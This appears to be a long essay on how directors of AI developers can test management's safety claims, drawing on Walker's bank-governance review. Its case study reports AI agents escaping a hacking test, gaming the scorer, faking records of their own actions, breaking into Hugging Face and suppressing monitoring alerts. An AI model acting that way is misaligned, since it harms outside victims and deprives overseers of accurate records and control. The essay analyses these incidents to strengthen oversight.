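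On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

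The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of this delay and of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a waiting period of 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
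| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The six weeks shrink to two or three days, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues, so the later training run can start with better methods. Eli Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and all of these figures are very uncertain. But Amodei's and Lifland's claims are compatible, because a company that starts late can lose much of its lead over rivals while making little difference to when the world faces dangerous AI.

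A board that judged the delay only by those days would conclude that it was nearly worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 4% a year, spread evenly. Three days then carry about 0.03 percentage points of risk, which the delay only postpones. If the company used the six weeks to reduce the year's risk from 4% to 3.9%, the gain would be about three times as large and would last after training resumed. Anthropic's directors should therefore ask what the company will have fixed by January.

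They could have prepared for that question in November. With a risk tolerance in place, they would know which attackers the company must be able to keep away from the weights by the time training starts. Each director and the head of security could have estimated in writing the chance of reaching that standard in six weeks. Christiano's guess of six to twelve months is about developers' security in general and might not apply to Anthropic's plan, but it suggests a forecast of 90% would need a good explanation. In a premortem, the directors might imagine that a thief copied the new model in June 2027 from a computer the security work had not covered.

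*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The board could decide now which test results would trigger an extension. For example, training would wait if outside attackers reached the weights, or if the monitors missed more than a set share of the misbehaviour that staff had planted. The directors would also have to agree on who could override the result and whether that person must give written reasons. Without such tests, they would have to decide in January what counts as satisfactory, when expensive computers would be ready for use and rivals would have had six more weeks to advance.

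## Which of management's safety claims must directors be able to test?

Executives make the same few safety claims whenever they seek board approval for a release, explain an accident or defend a budget. Directors need to know what evidence would refute each claim and who outside management could look for it, even if they couldn't refute the claim themselves.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who outside management could check | Competence required |
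|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | Skilled testers, with refusals switched off, miss a mark that staff wrote down beforehand | Testers with more time or better tools reach the mark | AISI, METR, Apollo Research | Evaluation |
| Its safeguards hold | Outside attackers fail after weeks of trying, and monitors catch planted misuse | One reliable way round the safeguards, or misuse that staff discover late | AISI, hired attackers | Evaluation, security |
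| The weights are secure | Security staff catch a staged theft, and know where every copy is | A staged theft succeeds, or a copy turns up on a laptop | Hired attackers, government security agencies | Security, national security |
| We understand the incident and have contained it | A full timeline, and a search that finds the known incidents and no others | A victim or an outsider finds something the company missed | The victim, METR, state investigators | Machine learning, security |
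| The safety team has the people and authority it needs | Delays the team asked for and got, and warnings that reached the top quickly | Warnings that stalled, or objections that executives overruled without giving reasons | Former staff, evaluators who work with the team | Machine learning, to judge what the work needs |
| We will stop if the danger rises | A written trigger, a named decision-maker, a rehearsal and past stops | The company passed a trigger, or reworded it, and carried on | Regulators, outside evaluators | Catastrophic-risk judgment |
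| We cannot slow down because rivals will not | Rivals' releases, and the measured cost of earlier delays | A rival slows down, or an earlier delay turns out to have cost little | Independent benchmark testers, government officials, the rivals themselves | National security, catastrophic-risk judgment |

A board can hire specialists to test the claims about thresholds, safeguards and the security of the weights, as long as it allows for the flaws in evaluations and specifies the security level it expects. The other four claims are harder to delegate because they are largely about how the company behaves.

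### "We understand the incident and have contained it"

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent breaks into a practice target and retrieves a piece of data as proof. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first account, on July 21, that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had taken test answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. On the same day, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, published their own findings after six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

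OpenAI did not say how many agents were involved in total. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 on the unsanctioned message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on the board posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. OpenAI's account covers a longer period, starting with the first message, which an agent left on May 12. Staff wiped the board in early July while rebuilding a damaged system, without realising its significance, and agents had a new board running by July 8.

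The two accounts also differ over what the agents were after. In August OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's own evidence seems to fit that better. It found that most of the agents already had the right flag, because they had worked out how to cheat, but feared that the scorer would reject a flag they had obtained that way. An agent that already has the answer has little reason to break in and steal it. (The fear was groundless, since OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check.)

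The fix depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted the answers, OpenAI could restrict access to them. If they wanted to fool the scorer, any scored test might prompt similar behavior, and the company's records are also a target for tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked small parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These fakes were obvious trial runs, but the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones that they had missed. When executives cite the logs, a director should ask how they know the logs are accurate.

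One cause of the incident, giving agents tasks they could not solve, looks fairly well established. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise a broken task and stop. A director can check this by asking how often the newest model stops when staff give it a task they know is impossible.

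Outsiders have confirmed much less of the rest. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did between June 26 and July 13 and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which went on until July 19. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for the claim "contained", though the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI.

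The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had so much to read that they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read it for them. That model had played a minor part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5% of the agents' activity according to Greenblatt (2026).

Some readers of the LessWrong version of the report refused to call it independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and will decide whom to invite next time. One wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues reply that they disclosed any important removals in the text, and that OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps. But they admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from letting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting.

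Directors don't have to accept the same limits. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. OpenAI said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and getting regular briefings. The committee should have asked for the private report, and could have asked outsiders to answer the questions the agreement left out.

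They would also have been wise not to settle on a view too early. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls assuming that reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were garbled. Even an accurate claim that the incident was contained would cover only that incident. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat.

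### California's allegations about safeguards

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names as a defendant the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee oversees safety.

Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during testing, did not follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has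 ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI answers that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives this some support, reporting that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. But OpenAI's directors shouldn't take much comfort from that, since other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

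OpenAI concedes part of the charge about safeguards. It had switched off protections that its customers' models have, to bring out the models' full hacking ability. That justifies removing the refusals, but not leaving the test unwatched, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face, though some of that may be hindsight, because it improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but not about the next internal test that runs without them. Directors should ask what staff have put in place of each safeguard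 they turn off in a test.

The suit also raises two factual questions that the board could settle without waiting for a judge. One is how many incidents there have been. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The undisclosed ones may all have been minor. Directors should have the whole list, with a line on what happened in each incident and, for the undisclosed ones, who decided not to publish them.

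The other is who noticed the attack. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says its own alert went off on July 19, staff made the connection the next day, and they then told Hugging Face, which had already announced the break-in on July 16. The alert and the first message between the companies are both timestamped, so a director can ask to see them. Even in OpenAI's version, the alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

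### "The safety team has the people and authority it needs"

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. The team worked out whether models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. Constantin (2026) repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, then added OpenAI's denial and conceded that the publication should have asked for comment first.

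OpenAI's spokesperson said that the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now handle separate risks, so the dispute is mostly about whether that still counts as a team.

Directors should ask who would notice a danger that falls between the leaders' subjects, rather than spend long on the word. The Hugging Face incident looked like odd behaviour in training, and then like a crashed server, before it became a break-in. One team saw agents using a message board in late May, a different team dealt with the crash in July, and the leaders in charge of the July response didn't know how much the messages mattered. Constantin's worry that no single team now has the whole picture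 is therefore reasonable. But the old arrangement was apparently still in place when the May warning stalled, so keeping it would not have been enough. Specialists who sit among researchers may also hear about problems sooner.

Authority is harder to judge from outside. In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen (2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over as OpenAI's head of safety. Someone in that position can stop a research project without asking another department, but also has research deadlines to meet. The board should know who decides when safety conflicts with those deadlines.

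In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The researchers say the dismissals will make their colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Directors can read the investigation file, which the public can't. They should also find out whether safety staff are now more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators, because the board relies on those evaluators too.

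To test management's claims about the safety team, directors could ask for a few numbers, such as how many safety posts are vacant, how much computing power the team asked for and how much it got, and how many days it had with the last model before release. They would learn more from a list of each time in the past year that safety staff asked for a delay, a new test or a halt, with what happened next and who, if anyone, overruled them. If the list is empty, either every release was uncontroversial or people have stopped objecting. Directors should be able to find out which by talking privately with several of the safety staff, including some who have left.

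### "We will stop if the danger rises"

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause even if its rivals carried on.

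A director can't infer from those two facts that OpenAI stops and Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic announced its training delay in November without any such promise in force, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

Shelving a model costs money, so it is good evidence that management is willing to stop a release. But the shelved model still exists, and unless the company restricts it, staff can go on using it and a thief could still take it. OpenAI's conduct that summer is better evidence of willingness to stop training. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. But it paused after its agents had attacked another company, and a board needs to know whether management would stop before something like that happens.

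The directors should also have asked what changed between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff may have fixed the deception, but the newer model may instead have been better at recognising the tests, or somebody may have relaxed the standard. Results for both models on the same tests, alongside September's standard, would do much to show which of these happened.

The main argument for dropping a unilateral promise to pause is that a careful company that stops alone may just lose customers and influence to careless ones. If so, its executives would probably break the promise when the time came, and it is more honest not to make it. But a promise gives directors and employees something to hold executives to when stopping becomes expensive. Without one, the board has to decide each case afresh, mostly on facts that management supplies, so Anthropic's decision to drop its promise left its directors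 with more to do. They should have management's reasons in writing, along with the conditions under which the company would still stop alone.

A board could most easily test a much smaller promise. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Directors can ask for a surprise drill at three in the morning and time the response. They can also ask whether an alert could fail to reach staff, since the 30 minutes don't start until somebody receives one. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, as Boone notes.

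### "We cannot slow down because rivals will not"

This sounds like a plain statement of fact, but it bundles several claims together, and a board can check only some of them.

| Part of the argument | Fact or prediction? | What a board can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' models are as good as ours | A fact for released models, a guess for unreleased ones | Look at independent benchmarks and have staff try the rivals' products |
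| Rivals are not slowing down | A fact, up to today | Read their announcements, and ask what exactly they have paused |
| A delay would cost us customers | A prediction, with facts to go on | Look at sales during and after earlier delays |
| Rivals would carry on if we stopped | A prediction | Ask them, and ask the governments that talk to them |
| They would be less careful than we are | A prediction, with facts to go on | Compare published safeguards and known incidents |
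| The world is safer if we stay ahead | A prediction | Ask what would change management's mind, since nothing will settle it in time |

Rivals did sometimes slow down in 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses. OpenAI said its work on safeguards significantly delayed its research, yet it still had a new flagship model on sale in November. One case can't show that delays do little harm, but it makes it hard to argue that any delay would ruin a company.

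Directors should ask for dates when management makes predictions without them. OpenAI wrote in August that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". If "soon" means two months, holding a model back for two months does little to keep its abilities away from criminals. If it means a year, the same delay gives defenders two months in which few attackers have anything similar. A rival's progress doesn't make the company's own agents less likely to escape in either case. Executives who cite rivals' progress as a reason not to delay should therefore say which danger they mean.

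Management should also say how long a delay it is objecting to. For example, OpenAI would hardly have lost its place at the frontier by running existing monitors on the July tests.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. OpenAI's executives can point to Anthropic and Anthropic's to OpenAI, and both will be right as long as both boards accept the argument. A company could instead offer to stop if named rivals do the same and let outsiders check. A director can find out how seriously management takes that idea by asking whether anyone has drafted the terms, consulted a competition lawyer or called the other company.

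Some directors may agree too readily that the company can't slow down. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### A release memo, marked up

The memo below, the model and all the figures are invented. The right-hand column lists the questions a competent director might write beside each line.

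| Invented memo: release of Model K | Director's questions |
|---|---|
| "Model K is below our thresholds for biology and cyber." | How far below? What score would have put it above, and when did you write that down? Who tried to bring out its full ability, and for how long? |
| "In 400 adversarial trials, our safeguards did not fail once." | Were these 400 different attacks or 40 attacks reworded? Even if they were all different, the failure rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 failures in a million attempts. Can we live with that? |
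| "A copy of the weights is available to the product team for final checks." | Why do they need their own copy? Is it behind the same limits on outgoing traffic as the original, and who deletes it afterwards? |
| "We have understood and contained the June sandbox incident." | Who saw the first sign, and how many days passed before you heard? Has anyone from outside confirmed the cause? Did your search for similar incidents find the June one? |
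| "The safety team supports release." | All of them? What did they ask for and not get? Which of them can we talk to today without you in the room? |
| "We will withdraw the model if serious misuse emerges." | What counts as serious? Who decides at the weekend? Have you ever rehearsed it, and how long did it take? |
| "A four-week delay would hand the market to our main rival, which will launch this month." | How do you know it will launch? What did our last delay cost? What could the safety team finish in four weeks that it hasn't finished now? |

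## How do directors challenge management constructively?

A director who spots a weakness in a safety report still has to raise it in front of executives who would rather move on. Several British banks with experienced financiers on their boards got into serious trouble in the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2009 the prime minister asked David Walker, a banker and former regulator, to find out what had gone wrong, and Walker's *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009) came out that November.

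### What Walker found on the banks' boards

Walker thought a board should take a big decision in four steps. Executives present a proposal, directors challenge it, the board decides, and the executives get full authority to carry out the decision. Many boards had apparently skipped the challenge.

Lack of knowledge explained only part of this, because knowing about banking made no difference unless directors used that knowledge to press questions. Walker suspected that directors without financial experience had taken too much comfort from colleagues who had it. Directors tended to ask whether the bank had followed its procedures, when somebody should have been asking whether its strategy was sound.

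Walker blamed boards mainly because banks in the same country, under the same regulators, had fared very differently. He attributed this to how they were run. The investigators of BP made no such comparison. But running a bank involves much more than challenge in the boardroom, and Walker did not show that directors of the healthier banks had asked harder questions.

Andrew Kakabadse (2009), in *The Walker Report and the State of UK Corporate Governance*, argued that directors already had the powers they needed and that the real problem was the culture of investment banking. The Institute of Directors, in *The Walker Review of corporate governance*, complained that Walker's July draft blamed behaviour but made rather timid proposals for training directors and evaluating boards.

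### Time, the chair and group behaviour

Outside directors of big British banks and insurers typically spent about 25 days a year on the job. Walker wanted several directors on each major bank's board to spend at least 30 to 36. Some respondents objected that a fixed minimum would put off serving chief executives and people from overseas. Walker rejected the idea of a full-time outside director, who might get in the executives' way. OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 listed 3 hours a week for some outside directors, or about 20 working days a year.

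Walker gave the chair most of the responsibility for making challenge normal, and expected the chair of a major bank to spend about two-thirds of their working time on the role. The chair has to get directors the right information, leave enough time for the big questions, draw out doubts and then bring the board to a decision. If no candidate had both banking experience and a record of leading boards, Walker would give more weight to leadership, because a chair could learn about banking more quickly than they could learn to lead a board.

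An annex on the psychology of boards, by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations and the firm Crelos, warns of groupthink, in which people want agreement so much that they stop testing ideas. It also warns of members who stay silent and leave the work to others. The annex claims that both problems get worse as a group grows, and recommends 8 to 12 people for a board and 5 to 9 for a committee. By that standard, Anthropic's two-member safety and risk committee would be too small. But the annex bases its limit for boards on how many relationships a human brain can keep up, citing the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose well-known figure for that is about 150, far more than 12.

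The annex is more useful on how boards treat their own committees. A board uneasy about a difficult subject may leave it to specialists, then begin to suspect them of deceiving it, and finally reject what they recommend. The annex explains this with psychoanalytic ideas that are hard to test, but the pattern is easy to imagine at an AI company whose safety committee asks for an expensive delay.

### From Walker to the current British code

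Under Britain's governance code, outside directors were already supposed to "constructively challenge" proposals before the financial crisis, but on several bank boards they didn't. That is a good reason not to expect much from a code's wording. Walker wanted each bank director's letter of appointment to include the duty, so that a director who never challenged anyone would be failing to do a stated part of the job.

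In its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) still asks outside directors for "constructive challenge". Under the code, the chair must promote openness and debate, and should meet the outside directors without executives present. If a director has a concern that the board can't resolve, the minutes should record it. An outside director who resigns over such a concern should explain it in writing to the chair, for the whole board to read.

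The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) lists warning signs of a bad decision, including a dominant personality, too little time for debate, and managers who bring matters to the board for sign-off rather than discussion. For major decisions, it suggests commissioning an independent report or appointing a devil's advocate. Under the guidance, the chief executive should also give the board a balanced account of where senior managers disagree.

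The code covers companies listed in Britain, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to follow it. Listed companies can also depart from its detailed provisions if they explain why. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) found that 39 of 100 companies had departed from at least one. That figure is weak evidence of how much boards challenge management, because a company can comply with every provision and still have a board that doesn't question its executives.

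### Five acts of challenge

Challenge is easier to recognise when it is described as actions that anyone in the room could see a director take. In an invented example, an AI company's executives want to let AI agents work overnight on its research computers with only an automated monitor watching them. Staff planted 200 harmful actions in the agents' work, and the monitor caught 196, or 98%.

A director could begin by asking what assumption is behind the 98% figure. It is a guide to real misbehaviour only if agents would misbehave in the ways staff thought of when they planted the actions.

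The director could then ask the head of research what would change their mind. Suppose the answer is that a person should stay on the night shift if the monitor catches less than 90% of harmful actions devised by somebody else. They then have an agreed test and don't need to argue about whose instinct is better. If the head of research can't name any result that would change their mind, the 98% wasn't the real reason for the proposal.

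Refusing an inadequate answer is probably the hardest of the five, because by then everyone else wants to move on to the next item. "The team is very confident" gives the team's opinion without the evidence for it, and "we are looking into it" doesn't include a date for an answer. The director has to repeat the question, say what would answer it, and ask the chair to postpone the decision until the answer arrives. If a director does this over every small point, the others will soon stop listening.

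For a second opinion, the board could ask an outside group to devise 60 new harmful actions for testing the monitor. If the monitor catches only 45 of them, or 75%, a person should stay on the night shift by the head of research's own standard. The FRC's guidance says directors should be able to get independent advice at the company's expense. Walker was wary of routine outside advice, which he thought could cause needless friction with executives, but he made an exception for questions of risk. The board should choose the adviser itself, since management might pick someone likely to agree with it.

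If the board approves the plan anyway, the director can vote against it and have the minutes record the dissent and the reason for it, the 75% figure. Other directors then have to say why they were not persuaded, and a later inquiry can see who knew what. Company lawyers may prefer brief minutes because shareholders can use minutes in court, as Boeing's shareholders did.

Under Walker's four steps, a director who loses the vote should support the decision. That makes sense for most business strategy, where constantly reopening decisions would leave executives unable to act. It is harder to accept when the director thinks the decision could cause an irreversible disaster. Such a director can at least ask the board to agree to revisit the decision on a set date or if a test produces a specified result.

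### What researchers have seen in boardrooms

*Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion* notes that direct observation of boards at work is "very rarely available", so most researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as how often a board meets.

Minutes are one of the better records of how directors challenge management. *What do Boards Really Do?*, by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, uses a year's minutes from each of a group of companies in which the Israeli government held a controlling stake. According to the NBER's summary of the study, the minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at nine companies between 2007 and 2009. Management gave the directors only one option on 99% of the issues discussed. The boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, and asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues.

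A low rate of disagreement could mean that directors were timid, that chief executives dropped proposals they expected the board to reject, or that the arguments took place before the meeting. The boards were not entirely passive, since in 63% of meetings they asked for something, took an initiative or failed to vote with the chief executive. For an AI company, it is more worrying that boards saw only one option 99% of the time. A board that sees only a proposal to release a model this month can't easily judge the downsides of waiting a month or releasing it to fewer customers.

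*Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, by Veltrop, Bezemer and Nicholson, draws on video of board meetings at five Australian corporations, interviews with participants, and a survey covering 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. When directors and a chief executive disagreed, it mattered whether the chair drew other people into the discussion. The interviews suggested that this worked by giving directors psychological safety, the belief that they can speak up without humiliation or punishment, and the survey supported this.

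The study is good evidence of how directors challenge management, but weaker evidence of what challenge achieves, because neither the video nor the survey shows that the companies made fewer bad decisions. The five companies may also be unusually open, since they let researchers film their boards. And a survey can't easily show whether a good chair makes directors speak up or the chair only looks good because the directors are outspoken.

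### Why directors stay silent

Walker offered several explanations for why directors don't challenge management. A director may not know how to phrase a question on a complicated subject. Colleagues may regard a challenge as disruptive or even disloyal. A chief executive with a long record of success is especially hard to question, though Walker thought such a person most needed to be questioned. Silence also leads to more silence, because each director takes the others' silence for agreement.

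James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors at American companies and reported in 2005 that they tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their doubts about the company's strategy. A chair can bring out shared doubts with little effort by asking every director to send in their biggest concern before the meeting and reading out the list without names.

Directors may also have personal reasons to keep quiet. *Conflict makes for effective boards* (Board Agenda, 2016) notes that a director can benefit from going along with others' opinions and flattering them. The researchers say that directors who have agreed what the board is for disagree more about its work but have less personal conflict. In their research, too, this depended on the chair's leadership.

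A pleasant atmosphere is not enough for constructive challenge, and may even get in the way. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Being “nice” in the boardroom can pose a risk to good governance* makes this point and quotes Amy Edmondson, the scholar best known for work on psychological safety. Edmondson says psychological safety means telling the truth even when that is uncomfortable, and has nothing to do with being nice.

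### Hearing from staff who disagree

Even directors who are willing to challenge management can't raise a concern they haven't heard about. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in the cold. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about their objections. At an AI company, the staff who ran a test are the most likely to know that it was weak, and they report to the executives who want to release the model.

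This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, matters to its directors. The dismissals became public on October 1, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On October 8 they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI groups, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

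OpenAI said the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no details of what they had done.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI denies this.

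Most of all, the researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work as they used to. This is a chilling effect, in which people who have broken no rule become more cautious because they can't tell what is allowed. It could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, and vague public reasons make it more likely.

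The chilling effect is so far a fear, and nobody has published a measurement of it. Directors could look for it by tracking how many concerns safety staff raise. Suppose the usual number is about 12 a quarter. A fall to 9 would mean little, because chance alone would produce 9 or fewer about 25% of the time, but it would produce 4 or fewer less than 1% of the time. If the number fell that far, an anonymous survey could help show whether staff had become afraid to report problems or had fewer to report.

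### Keeping the channels open

Under the British code, staff should have a confidential way to raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, and the board should review the reports and ensure they are independently investigated. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024. Anonymity doesn't protect people much in a small team, though, because a manager can easily guess who reported a test result that only three people have seen.

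Regular private meetings may work better. If a director on the safety committee talks to a few randomly chosen safety staff every month, attending doesn't signal that someone has a concern. The board could also require every proposal to release a model to include a page written by the staff who disagree, which executives may answer but not edit. The FRC's guidance relies on the chief executive to describe such disagreements fairly, which is hard for someone who has already taken a side.

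Staff need a written rule on what they may share with outside evaluators such as METR, and someone who can answer a doubtful case within a day. Staff can't be expected to work out the limits from news of who lost their job. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in such a rule, because rivals and foreign governments want its secrets.

Walker recommended stronger protection for chief risk officers at banks. They would have direct access to the chair of the board's risk committee, and the bank would need the board's agreement before removing them. An AI company could give its head of safety the same protection. Extending it to every researcher would draw directors into routine personnel decisions and might shield people who had leaked secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to have a lawyer who answers to the safety committee read the file before the company dismisses anyone over their contact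 with an outside evaluator. At OpenAI, the committee could still ask such a lawyer to review the October dismissals.

### When challenge goes wrong

Directors can challenge management just for show. Those who know their questions are being counted may ask easy ones for the minutes, and executives may leave a small flaw in a proposal for them to find. Appointing an official devil's advocate can also be for show. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate. The subjects weren't company directors, but the result is another reason to invite a researcher who opposes a release instead of asking a director to pretend to oppose it.

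Challenging management can also slow a company down. Every second opinion takes time, and some delays do more harm than good, such as a delay in releasing a fix for a security flaw. Boards can limit these delays by reserving their most thorough challenges for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

Disagreement about the work can also turn into personal hostility, as it arguably had between some of OpenAI's directors and Altman by November 2023. *How boards manage the tension between cognitive conflict and cohesiveness* warns that differences of opinion may damage a board's ability to keep working together, and so its performance. Executives who feel attacked will probably tell the board less than they did before.

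Studies have not measured these costs and benefits well. *Mind the gap*, a study of German companies, found that a large age difference between the chair and the chief executive was associated with more monitoring and a higher company value where the need for monitoring was greater. The paper argues that the age difference leads to disagreement, but two people born 20 years apart may still agree. Share prices would also be a poor measure of whether a board had made a catastrophe less likely. No study has shown how much challenge a board needs, or that more of it prevents disasters.

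A forceful director may also be wrong. In the example of the overnight agents, the monitor could have caught 59 of the outside group's 60 actions. The director's suspicion about the 98% would have been reasonable, but that result would have resolved it, and demanding a third and fourth test would be obstruction. Directors who ask executives what would change their minds should be ready to answer the same question, preferably before the results come in.

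## How is directors' knowledge of AI defined and measured?

Several organisations publish guides to what directors should know about AI, and consultancies survey boards to find out how many directors know it. Nearly all of this work concerns companies that use AI, such as banks and manufacturers. Companies that build frontier models seem to have no established equivalent, so a developer looking for a standard would probably start with the general guides.

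### What the general guides expect

*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), divides a board's work on AI into strategy, spending, risk, and the board's own skills and procedures. It recommends that directors agree on why AI matters to the company, approve its AI budget, ask for a map of the AI tools in use and hear regularly from experts. One measure of success it suggests is the share of pilot projects that go into full use.

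Sandlin and colleagues want experts to brief the board as "a governing, non-technical body". That would be a poor description of a board that has to decide whether a model is safe to sell, though it is reasonable for a supermarket chain's board. They also warn against "circular governance", in which executives decide how the board oversees them. This warning applies even more to AI developers, because their executives supply most of the safety evidence.

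In *The AI reckoning*, an article from the consultancy McKinsey, Baig, Dave and colleagues (2025) vary their advice by how much a company depends on AI. They say directors "do not need to be data scientists", but that a company with AI at the centre of its strategy needs enough directors with product and AI experience to be "credible challengers to management". Of the general guides, this comes closest to asking for technical directors. But the questions it suggests for such boards are mostly about competitive advantage, market size and resources, and none is about whether the product might be too dangerous to release.

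*Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, by Robert Maciejko and three co-authors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, sets out a framework called STAR. Directors ask where AI will create or destroy value, whether the company's defences keep up with AI-powered attacks, whether it can carry out its plans, and how much risk it will accept. Maciejko and his co-authors cite Claude Mythos Preview's escape from its test environment as a reason for other companies to improve their defences, but directors of the company that built the model needed to know why it escaped and whether it would do so again.

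The STAR framework also compares AI risk to credit risk, since a good bank makes some bad loans and sets money aside to cover them. The comparison works for a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers, but no reserve could cover an irreversible catastrophe.

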